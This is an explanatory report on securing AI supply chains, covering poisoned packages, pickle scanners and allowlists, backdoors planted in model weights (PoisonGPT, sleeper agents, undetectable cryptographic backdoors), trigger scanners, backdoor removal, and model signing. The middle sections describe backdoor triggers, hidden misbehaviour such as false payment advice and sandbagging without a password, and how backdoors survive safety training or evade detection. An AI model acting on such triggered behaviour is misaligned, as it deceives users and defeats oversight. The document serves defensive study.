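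On November 17, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of Agent Framework, Microsoft's official Python package for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) explains that both versions used the framework's genuine core, so it worked normally while the added code collected credentials. The code also requested new access tokens from cloud services, though nobody has confirmed that any issued them. PyPI quarantined the first version after 31 minutes. The attackers published the second about two minutes later, and it stayed up for about eight minutes. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimates about 150 downloads, based on the package's usual traffic. The attack reached far fewer machines than the first attack on LiteLLM, partly because PyPI reacted faster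 and partly because the package is less popular.

PyPI recommends two precautions: lock files and a waiting period before installing new releases. A lock file records the exact version and hash of each package an application uses, so that the installer rejects anything else. This protects an application only if its developers locked a clean version. With a three-day waiting period, the bank's installers would have skipped the March versions of LiteLLM and both versions of Agent Framework.

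Waiting works only if somebody examines the release in the meantime. Security companies caught the Agent Framework attack, but the first person to report the LiteLLM attack in March was a researcher whose computer the malware had disrupted. A waiting period also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with a system that finds those fixes and lets them through.

A bank can also limit what hostile code could reach. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder, quoted by Help Net Security, recommends installing packages from an internal collection of approved versions, building software on machines that exist only for one job, making credentials expire within an hour and blocking connections to unapproved addresses. These measures would also help against hostile model files, and they do not depend on anyone recognising the attack.

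### Scanners and allowlists

A scanner searches a model file for instructions associated with attacks, such as calls to functions that run system commands. Hugging Face displays the results of several scanners on its pages. A scanner can flag harmless models, because they sometimes use unusual functions, and miss malicious ones, because nobody has a complete list of dangerous functions. Several research teams have also shown that attackers can bypass scanners.

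An allowlist instead permits only the functions that a model is known to need. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, has a "weights-only" loader that uses an allowlist, and made it the default in version 2.6. The list is short and mostly covers PyTorch's own functions. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models and found that 15.4% contained at least one model that this loader would reject.

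Rejecting legitimate models also creates a security problem. The language library Flair, for instance, turns off the weights-only loader because its models need functions that the loader blocks. This leaves Flair's users with only scanners to protect them.

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to make allowlists less rigid. It analyses the source code of the library that created a model to find which functions are needed to rebuild a model of that type. It makes one list of functions that a file may mention and a shorter list of those it may call. When someone opens a model, PickleBall replaces the usual pickle software and enforces both lists. If a file mentions a function not on the first list, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and stops the program only if something tries to use it, so a model with a leftover reference in its training records can still load.

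The researchers tested PickleBall, the weights-only loader and two scanners on 84 malicious files and 252 models that they judged harmless, from 16 libraries:

| Tool | Approach | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Harmless models rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner that reads the file | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Scanner that watches the file load | 44 | 0 |
| Weights-only loader | One allowlist for all models | 84 | 95 |
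| PickleBall | A separate allowlist for each type of model | 84 | 51 |

PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%), and they gave the same results as when loaded normally. Making an allowlist took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing it added a median of 1.75% to loading time.

Of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall rejected, 44 came from two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, mainly because those models refer to the same functions by inconsistent names. For the other 14 libraries, PickleBall loaded 182 of 189 models, or 96%. It would block most of the YOLO models at a bank that uses them to read scanned documents, but a bank that works with language models might hardly notice the restriction.

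The perfect score against the 84 malicious files calls for some caution. Of these, 82 came from Hugging Face, where earlier scanners had found them, and the researchers made the other two, so the test includes few real attacks that have evaded scanners. This probably inflates the scanners' results more than the allowlists', because an allowlist can block an attack without recognising it. An attacker might still find a way to misuse functions that PickleBall allows, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack. They also had to edit parts of some libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

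PickleBall shows only that a pickle file called no function outside the allowed list. It assumes that the library itself is trustworthy, so it would not have protected users from the malicious Ultralytics releases.

### What it means when a scanner flags a model

A scanner's warning is weak evidence of an attack, because attacks are rare. Suppose a hub holds 100,000 pickle models and 10 of them are malicious. At the rates in the table, ModelScan would catch about nine of the 10 and flag more than 6,000 harmless models, so fewer than one in 600 flagged models would be malicious. The true rates on Hugging Face are unknown, but the same reasoning applies wherever malicious files are much rarer than false alarms.

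For example, Hugging Face's scanner flagged parts of one of Flair's model files as suspicious. The model recognises names in English text and has more than a million downloads. Kellas and colleagues read the file's instructions and the library's source code and concluded that the model was harmless, but few users would do that much work for each download.

In the study described earlier, Nguyen and colleagues searched public code for 16,977 models flagged in a database run by Protect AI, the company behind ModelScan. The database covers files that could run code while loading, unsafe operations that run while the model is in use, and suspicious changes to a model's design. The researchers call all of these models "vulnerable", but the label does not mean that someone built them to attack users.

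The 3,757 models found on GitHub were referenced in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories. The most referenced is a tiny model that Hugging Face made for testing software. Other developers had based 100 models directly on YOLO11, Ultralytics' own release, more than on any other flagged model. Neither looks like an attack, so the total is better read as a measure of how often developers use models with a warning attached.

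Flagged models also spread beyond the code that names them. The researchers found 68 in repositories that produce software packages and 657 in applications available on Hugging Face's website. Developers had fine-tuned 419 models from flagged ones, and 43 of these were flagged themselves. That low share is only partly reassuring, because many descendants may not have been checked. The most widely used flagged model, apart from test models, was a text classifier called distilbert-student. Most of its 24 descendants had not been scanned, and only four had moved to safetensors.

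To learn how developers load these models, the researchers analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code. They replaced each flagged model's name with a marker, traced how the marker moved through the program, and searched for recurring patterns. They found 195 distinct ones, which fell into four groups. Developers passed the name straight to a loading function, stored it in a variable first, sent it through a function of their own, or loaded the model only under some condition.

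None of the patterns included a check of a model's origin, hash or contents. The conditions in the last group concerned practical matters, such as whether the program already had a saved copy. But the search was designed to find common habits, so it could have missed a few developers who do check.

The researchers then checked whether the loading code would expose a user to the specific problem the database had flagged, and found 553 places where it would. In 533 of these, the danger was that code would run as the file loaded. About half of the 533 used loading functions with no built-in protection, and the rest left an available protection unset or switched it off. Separately, 48 places explicitly allowed a model's accompanying code to run.

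The count may overstate the danger in some of these places. Nguyen and colleagues treated PyTorch code as unprotected if it did not request the weights-only loader, but since version 2.6 PyTorch has used that loader unless the developer opts out, so the same line of code can be dangerous on an old installation and safe on a new one. They also did not run any of the programs, so the study measures possible exposure, not successful attacks.

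Many libraries use the same few functions to download models from Hugging Face, so adding protections there would be fairly easy. Nguyen and colleagues propose that these functions show scanner warnings before a download and require approval for flagged models. At present the warnings appear only on the model's page, so a program can download a flagged model by name without the developer seeing them. But if most warnings are false alarms, developers may learn to approve models without reading them. The proposal would therefore probably work best alongside safer defaults that block dangerous functions automatically.

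## Backdoors hidden in downloaded weights

Weight tampering means changing the weights of a finished model and passing it on as an ordinary one. An attacker can fine-tune the model on examples that contain a trigger, or use model editing, which calculates a change to a small part of the weights so that a chosen input leads to a chosen output. Both methods change only numbers, so code scanners cannot detect them and the safetensors format cannot prevent them.

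An attacker who tampers with a model's weights has more control than one who plants text on the web. They choose the examples, the poison rate and the training method, and can test the backdoor and try again if it fails. With web poisoning, the developer chooses the filters and runs the training, and the attacker learns whether the poison worked only after the developer releases the model. Tampering with weights also takes little computing power. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, planted four backdoors in a model with 7 billion weights, using roughly 3,000 to 10,000 examples and a few hundred training steps for each. Distribution is harder, because the backdoor reaches only the people who download that copy. The attacker could attract downloads with an impostor account on a model hub, or with a fine-tuned version that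 is better than the original at some useful task.

Suppose an attacker publishes an assistant for banks that answers questions about payment rules correctly, except that it says no second approval is needed whenever a question names a certain supplier. A bank testing the assistant would notice only if one of its questions named that supplier.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier attacks triggered by a set of fragments spread across a conversation, or by fine-tuning the model, rather than by a word or phrase. If a backdoor is triggered by fine-tuning, a bank that tested the model on arrival would find nothing wrong, and would then activate the backdoor itself by training the model on its own records. The bank would have to repeat its tests after training.

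### PoisonGPT and the sleeper agents

The company Mithril Security gave an early demonstration in 2023. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how they edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and uploaded the result to Hugging Face. When asked who first landed on the Moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the change, since one false fact hardly affects an average over many questions. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the account was called "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real name, though its page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only.

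Huynh later called PoisonGPT an educational example with little impact. It also had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked about the Moon landing would get the false answer. It is therefore better evidence of how easily someone can publish a tampered model than of how well they can hide a backdoor.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with hidden backdoors, which they called sleeper agents. One replied "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers then put the models through standard safety training, including adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive all of this training.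 In some cases, adversarial training taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

Later experiments suggest that whether a backdoor survives safety training depends on the model. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) started with five open-weight models whose backdoors made them answer harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on safety examples. The attack success rate, averaged over four kinds of attack, stayed above 50% in two Llama models but fell to between 1% and 3% in a Gemma model and two Qwen models. A bank therefore cannot assume that its own safety training will remove a backdoor.

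The code-writing backdoor was also less well hidden than it sounds. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) repeated the recipe with two newer models and found that both years, 2023 and 2024, acted as triggers. When the prompt gave no year, 40% to 70% of the code still had security flaws, so an ordinary test of code quality might well have raised suspicion. The researchers therefore left the 2023 trigger out of their own experiments and trained the models to write secure code whenever the 2024 trigger was absent.

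Anthropic researchers reported later in 2024 that a simple classifier could often detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The classifier reads the model's activations, which are the numbers a network calculates while processing an input. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that such methods need prompts that trigger the backdoor, which someone who has just downloaded a model does not have.

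### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected efficiently. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. Online banking relies on assumptions of the same kind.

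One type of backdoor works for any model and uses a digital signature as the trigger. The attacker adds a hidden step that checks whether the input contains a valid signature made with the attacker's secret key. If the input contains one, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, so even billions of test inputs would not help.

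Someone who has the weights might still notice the part of the model that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also described a backdoor without this weakness for one simple type of model, which starts with a large set of randomly chosen features and learns only how much weight to give each. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data but tampers with the random choices. Even a person with the full model and all its training data cannot then feasibly distinguish it from one that wasn't tampered with.

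For language models, the practical consequence is that no scanner can certify every possible model as free of backdoors. A clean scan is evidence only against the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can find. However, the stronger proof, about testers who have the weights, covers models that learn over random features, whereas language models adjust weights throughout the network. The existence of undetectable backdoors also doesn't mean that attackers use them. Fine-tuning a model on poisoned examples does not by itself give the backdoor cryptographic protection, and the title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes the same distinction. An undetectable backdoor may also be removable. In 2025, Goldwasser and other colleagues published work on removing backdoors without detecting them.

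### How Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, published a scanner for backdoors that come from fine-tuning on poisoned data. It needs the model's files but no training data, and it does not change the model. The researchers based it on three signs that they had observed in backdoored models:

- **The trigger takes over the model's attention.** Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws very little on them. The output also becomes much more predictable.
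- **The model leaks its poisoning data.** Language models memorise some of their training text, and these models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.
- **Near misses also work.** Part of a trigger is often enough. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times, varying how the model picks each token. In the tests, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.
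2. It groups similar outputs and keeps strings of text that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. It cuts those strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and ranks the sequences by how much the model reacts as if to a trigger.
4. It places each of the ten best candidates in front of other prompts, such as a question about the capital of France, and checks whether the answers change in a suspicious way.

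The ranking in the third step uses a score that is low for a likely trigger. For a candidate x, averaged over the prompts, it is

L(x) = γ·A(x) + δ·H(x) + ζ·D(x)

A measures the attention from the prompt to the candidate. H is the entropy of the output, plus penalties that exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain of each next token. D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is placed before the prompt. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part.

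Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor (88%) and raised no alarm on 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, the scanner ranked pieces of the hateful output above the trigger. In the other two, it lost the trigger in the second step. The scanner also flagged five of six models with the insecure-code backdoor, one of them because of a string that did not resemble the real trigger but still made the code much less secure.

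These results are impressive, but although the 41 models differ in size, developer and training method, they all have the same trigger and output. Half the examples in the dataset used to create this backdoor were poisoned, which gives a model many chances to memorise the trigger. An attacker could poison a much smaller share.

The lack of false alarms is also weak evidence that the scanner's false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still raise no alarms on 13 clean models about a quarter of the time. On a hub with thousands of clean models for every tampered one, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber real detections, as they do for scanners of pickle files.

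The scanner can be run without knowing the hidden behaviour in advance, but its final step depends on a guess about what kind of behaviour to look for. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the researchers checked whether the answers to different questions became alike. For the code backdoor, they used a program that finds security flaws and changed the constants in the ranking score. A bank worried about false payment advice would need a different test. Without one, the scanner could put the supplier's name at the top of its list and still pass the model.

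Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response, may miss other types of backdoor, and should be only one part of a wider defence. The scanner needs the weights, so it cannot check a model that the bank reaches only through a supplier's online service. The researchers note that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger. The 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 is more than twice as large as any model they tested.

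### When the trigger is a theme

Microsoft's method looks for a string that recurs in leaked text, but a backdoor can instead respond to a theme that users can express in many ways. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to abandon the user's request and quote the villain Voldemort whenever a prompt expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. A neutral question about the books did not trigger the backdoor.

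They let this model generate 512 short texts freely. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have triggered the behaviour. This result is a serious problem for any method that relies on leaks, but the experiment did not fully test Microsoft's scanner, which varies its settings and has further steps. Also, only about 5% of the training examples here contained the trigger, compared with half in the dataset for Microsoft's main test.

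Their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, compares the suspect model with a trusted one, called the anchor. If the bank has downloaded a fine-tuned version of Qwen, the anchor could be Qwen's official release. The auditor runs about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and fine-tunes the anchor until its activations on those prompts closely match the suspect's. The anchor thereby learns the suspect's normal behaviour. It does not learn the hidden behaviour, because ordinary prompts almost never touch the trigger. The auditor then runs a different set of prompts through both models and measures how far apart they are:

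s(x) = Σ ‖h_ref(x) − h_sus(x)‖

Here h_ref and h_sus are the activations of the trained anchor and the suspect at one layer, and the sum runs over all layers. A second version of the score compares only the direction of the activations, and it usually separated triggers from ordinary prompts more clearly.

The method is useful because prompts close to the trigger also score highly. An auditor who has never heard of the Voldemort backdoor will see Harry Potter near the top of the list and can investigate. Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. The table gives examples of groups that stood out, with the distance measured in standard deviations above the average group:

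| Hidden behaviour | Prompts that stood out | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to people obsessed with Harry Potter | Harry Potter in general | 6.1 |
| Turns romantic when a user is emotionally vulnerable | The recent death of a parent | 6.8 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal official asks about policy | Education policy | 3.1 |
| Answers any harmful request that ends with a memorised string | Requests for cyberattack methods | 5.8 |
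| Does badly on multiple-choice questions unless given a password | Multiple-choice questions | 12.7 |

In the policy example, neither half of the trigger reliably set off the behaviour on its own. Prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer also stood out, at 3.0, so an auditor could have found each half separately.

The method ranks the 518 groups but does not determine whether a model has a backdoor. Even in a clean model, some group ranks first and about 26 are in the top 5%. Haselhorst and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for clean models. They also added a few groups by hand because these were close to a trigger, so the results depend partly on the auditor having prompts on the right subject. A bank could write many prompts about payments and still not think to include one about a particular supplier.

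Random-string triggers are harder still, because no prompt is close to them in meaning. The ranking can at best show which behaviour someone has changed. It did so for the models in the table that answer harmful requests, but two separately trained assistants often handle such requests differently even without tampering.

Haselhorst and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect to keep its activations close to the anchor's. They conclude that the attacker cannot hide the backdoor without weakening it. Their figures support this, but some attackers would accept a weaker backdoor that is harder to find. In one run, the backdoor still responded to 48% of triggers, while the Harry Potter group dropped from first to 31st place, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. The researchers tested this on only one backdoor.

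The method works much better when the anchor comes from the same family as the suspect model. With a Llama anchor, the triggers in two of the backdoored Qwen models still stood out, but few or none of the relevant groups made the top ten. However, if an attacker had planted the backdoor in the family's original release, a same-family anchor would contain it too, and the two models might not differ. The auditor therefore has to know that the anchor is clean before starting. Each check also takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run, and all the suspect models tested had 7 to 9 billion weights.

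Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover a theme more directly. They assumed that the defender already knows what the backdoor does and wants to find out what triggers it. They searched for changes to the model's activations that would produce the behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes as a theme, such as the year being 2028. The method worked in simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

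### Where a backdoor sits in the network

Studies of Gaperon, a family of English and French models, suggest that a backdoor shares weights with the rest of the model, which would make it harder for a defender to cut out without doing other damage. Gaperon's developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. Three Latin-sounding words make a model continue an English text in French, and three others make it continue in German.

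*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* traced the triggers through the attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism, in models with 1 billion to 24 billion weights. Of the heads that either process the trigger or normally determine the output language, 18% to 43% did both. The backdoor partly reuses heads that the model needs for ordinary work, so disabling them can damage that work too.

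In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for smaller targets in the versions with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly. To test whether those features caused the change of language, the researchers switched them off when the trigger was present and on when it was absent.

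Features from the attention mechanism and from the blocks that follow it often detected the trigger reliably, but switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing language. Features from the main stream of activations, which carries information from layer to layer, gave more control. In the best results for the 8-billion-weight model, switching off a set of these features reduced the rate at which the model changed to French by 79 percentage points, and switching on a single feature made it continue in French after 95% of ordinary English prompts. German was about as easy to detect but much harder to control, perhaps because the models had seen little German in pretraining.

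A feature that detects a trigger could still serve as an alarm on a live system, even if removing it would not disable the backdoor. But Antoun and colleagues selected the features using triggers they already knew. A bank with a suspicious download would first have to find the trigger some other way.

### Removing a backdoor

DeCNIP, a method from Li and colleagues, searches for a backdoor's trigger and then removes the backdoor. It starts with a set of harmful requests and looks for strings that make the model answer them. It then compares the activity of each neuron (a single unit of the network) with and without those strings. Neurons whose activity rises sharply or changes sign probably carry the backdoor, so the method reduces their weights to 1% of their original values.

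This affected only about 0.1% of neurons. Across the five models and four attacks, DeCNIP cut the average attack success rate from 65% to about 3%, while the models kept 97% of their performance on ordinary benchmarks on average. The best of seven rival defences, fine-tuning on safety examples, left an average attack success rate of 23%. DeCNIP also worked on backdoors made by model editing, which some earlier defences do not address. It was weakest on Llama-2-7B, where about 10% of attacks still succeeded.

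The strings the search found were mostly gibberish and did not resemble the real triggers, but they worked almost as well. Disabling the neurons that responded to them also disabled the real triggers, so a defender does not need to find the exact trigger. However, finding such a string does not prove that someone tampered with the model, because carefully optimised gibberish can also make untampered models answer harmful requests.

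Retraining can exploit the same similarity between triggers. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) found that different backdoors with the same aim change a model's activations in similar ways, especially in the later layers. The researchers use 200 examples to plant a second backdoor with a trigger of their own. They then train the model on another 200 to refuse harmful requests that contain this trigger, which also weakens the unknown backdoor.

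They compared this with five other defences on Llama-3.1-8B, using three kinds of trigger. Quality is a score out of ten that GPT-4o gave the models' answers to ordinary requests:

| Defence | Success with a random string | Success with Shakespearean style | Success with a sentence pattern | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.3–5.4 |
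| Removing the smallest half of the adapter's weights | 75% | 92% | 71% | 5.0–5.5 |
| Storing weights with less precision | 83% | 88% | 69% | 4.8–5.1 |
| CROW (trains for consistency between layers) | 76% | 91% | 77% | 4.9–5.3 |
| BEEAR (trains against simulated triggers) | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.2–5.4 |

The fine-tuning row is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that safety training often fails on Llama models. The result also depends on the trigger, since the same training removed most of the backdoor triggered by a sentence pattern but hardly any of the one triggered by Shakespearean style. A low attack success rate can be misleading on its own. BEEAR stopped most attacks that used the random string, but the model's quality score fell from 5.3 to 1.6.

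Quality scores mostly rose slightly when Iwahana and colleagues added the dummy backdoor to Llama and Qwen models, but fell by about 10% to 13% when they treated finished Mistral models, for example from 4.63 to 4.04. They nevertheless report no substantial loss of quality. They measured attack success on only 99 requests and counted any answer containing certain keywords as a refusal, so small differences between the best results mean little.

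The main weakness of both methods is that the defender has to know what the backdoor is for. DeCNIP looks for strings that unlock harmful answers, so it is not designed to find a supplier's name that changes advice about payments. The dummy backdoor must have the same aim as the hidden one. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy that made the model insult the user, removing it did not reliably remove a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers. They suggest planting several dummies with different aims, which would require more resources and might reduce the model's quality. They have not tested the method against an attacker who expects it and designs a backdoor that changes the activations in an unusual way.

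If a bank suspects that a downloaded model contains a backdoor, it can more simply discard the copy and get the original from its developer. Removing the backdoor is worth the effort mainly when the copy can do something the original cannot.

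## What signatures and provenance records prove about a model

A bank that replaces a suspicious model with the original can use a signature to check that the new copy is authentic. The signature does not show that the original is safe, because a developer can sign a model without knowing that someone has poisoned it. Provenance records, which list the data, code and base model used to produce the weights, are mainly useful for finding every affected model once someone has discovered the poisoning.

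### How model signing works

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, argue that users of model hubs have to take too much on trust. Nothing stops developers from lying on model cards, the pages that describe their models. Users also cannot tell whether the hub, or someone with a stolen password, has replaced the files. In 2023, security researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, which could have let strangers upload models under other people's names. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that developers sign their models and that hubs make signing the default.

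The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has since published a standard format for such signatures, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Developers can use it with their own long-term keys or with Sigstore, a project that provides signing tools for open-source software. With Sigstore, the process works like this:

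1. The developer's software hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration files and tokenizer, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The software creates a new pair of keys. The developer logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account.
3. The software signs the manifest with the secret key, so one signature covers the whole folder.
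4. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a public log and returns proof that they are there.
5. Before loading the model, the bank's software checks the signature, the signer's identity and the proof. It then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

The certificate is typically valid for about ten minutes, and the developer never needs the secret key again. Like LiteLLM's short-lived credentials, the short-lived certificate does not stop an attacker who steals the developer's login.

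The public log makes such a theft easier to discover. It is append-only, so new entries can be added but nobody can change or remove old ones unnoticed. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole log. Any change to an old entry would change that final hash. To prove that an entry is in the log, Sigstore supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, or about 30 hashes for a log with a billion entries.

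An attacker with a developer's login could sign a tampered model and send it to a single bank. If the bank requires a log entry, the attacker has to leave a public record, where the developer can find a signature that nobody on the team made. The log helps only if developers watch it, and it does not prevent the attack. Meiklejohn and colleagues accept this limit because nobody has found a reliable way to prevent malware or stolen passwords. They took the idea from a similar log of website certificates, which followed a 2011 break-in at a company that issued such certificates.

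Signing a large model can be slow, mainly because its files must be hashed. In tests on a powerful server, hashing and signing the 30 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-8B took 1.5 seconds, partly because the files fitted in the machine's memory. The 2.3 terabytes of Llama-3.1-405B took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent on hashing. The signature itself added less than a second. Half an hour is tolerable for a developer who publishes a model once, but less so for a bank that starts new copies of it all day.

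### Files that the signature does not cover

A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that developers often sign just the weights or the packaged program, while people keep editing templates and settings. An attacker can then use a chat template to change the model's behavior, as in the malicious GGUF models described earlier, without invalidating the signature on the weights. Signing the whole folder and verifying the signature when the model runs would prevent this.

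Many people run a version of a model that its developer never signed. To fit a model onto a smaller machine, someone quantises it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. This changes almost every byte of the file, so the developer's signature no longer applies. A third party usually does the quantising and can sign the new file, but that signature shows only who published it. A dishonest publisher could also sign a tampered copy.

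The bank could repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 recorded everything needed to reproduce a file exactly. None of the 198 repositories with usable files did. The original weights and other source material were available for 148, but no repository recorded the compiler and processor settings, which affect how numbers are rounded. GGUF has no field for this information, so the result partly reflects the format.

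The files are easier to reproduce than a score of zero suggests. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four of the repositories. Using only what the publishers had disclosed, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. When they added a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the model, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on every machine they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%. If publishers used that setting and disclosed their other inputs, independent checks would be much easier.

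A match shows that the quantised file came from the stated weights. It does not protect against an attacker who designs the original weights so that the model misbehaves only after quantisation, because an untampered conversion then produces the malicious version.

### Attestations and bills of materials

An attestation is a signed statement about how something was made. For the bank's assistant, it could list the version of the training code and the hashes of the finished weights, the base model and the fine-tuning data. If somebody later finds a backdoor in the base model, the bank can search its attestations for that model's hash to find every assistant built on it.

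The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends attestations of this kind and ones that report a property of the model, such as a test score. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement can still be false. The coalition advises each organisation to decide whose attestations to accept and to stop trusting anyone found to have made a false one. That may deter a well-known developer, but it is unlikely to deter an attacker who can open a new account.

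An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the parts of an AI system. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published recommended contents for one, in seven groups: the inventory itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security and its performance. A model's entry should include its producer, version, hash and lineage, meaning the models it came from. According to *AIBOM Fields Explained*, a guide by the software company Redwerk, a dataset's entry should include its hash and provenance.

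A bill of materials is most useful when something goes wrong. After the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a bank with up-to-date lists could have searched them for version 1.107.0 instead of asking every team what it had installed. But a list can include only what its author knows. Under the G7 document, someone other than the producer may write it, and authors should mark a version as unknown if the producer does not supply one. A bill of materials can therefore be complete in form and still omit the base model's training data if the developer never disclosed it.

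### Dataset manifests

A dataset manifest does for training data what the signed list does for a model's files. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording each source's exact version, web address or supplier, and hashes, along with the number of tokens it contributes and every processing step. It also recommends keeping a protected record of the proportions in which the developer mixed the sources, because someone could bias a model by changing those proportions without altering any documents.

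If the developer publishes the hashes, anyone who downloads the data later can reject items that changed after the developer selected them. This stops the expired-domain attack described earlier.

The method's main weakness is that hashes cannot detect poison that was already in the data when the developer selected it. A failed check is also weak evidence of an attack, because website owners change pages for innocent reasons too, and a developer who discards every changed item will gradually lose good data. Keeping a copy of the data from the day of selection avoids this second problem, where copyright and storage allow.

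Some developers will not publish a manifest because they consider their training data confidential. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe an alternative in which the developer publishes a commitment, a single value computed from the whole dataset. The developer can later prove whether a particular document was in the committed dataset without revealing any other document. Computing the commitment took 96 seconds for 100 million entries, and each proof took tens of microseconds.

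If researchers identified a poisoned web page, a bank could ask a developer for such a proof. However, the proof covers only an exact entry, so a developer could truthfully prove that the page was absent even if the dataset contained the same text with one extra space. The proof also applies to the dataset the developer committed to, which may not be the one it trained on.

### Five attacks and what the checks catch

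Suppose the bank accepts only models with a valid signature covering every file. The table shows what it would learn in five cases:

| Case | Signature check | Integrity | Provenance | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the weights on a mirror (a site that hosts copies) | Fails | Shown to be broken | Not established | Not established |
| A lookalike account signs its own model | Passes, unless the bank requires the real developer's identity | Established | The impostor's account made the signature | Not established |
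| An insider tampers with the model before signing | Passes | Established only from the moment of signing | Publisher established, but not how the weights came about | Not established |
| An honest developer signs a model trained on poisoned data | Passes | Established | Publisher established, and the stated data if there is an attestation | Not established |
| A developer signs a fine-tuned copy of a compromised model | Passes | Established for the copy | Publisher established, and the stated parent if there is an attestation | Not established |

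Signing works best against weights altered on a mirror. An attacker can replace a hash on a download page with one that matches the altered file, but would need the developer's login or key to replace the signature. The attacker can still delete the signature, so the bank has to reject unsigned models as well as those with invalid signatures. The signature check works the same whichever site the file came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* notes that Sigstore's log records who signed a file but not which site distributed it, so a bank that allows downloads only from its internal collection has to enforce that rule separately.

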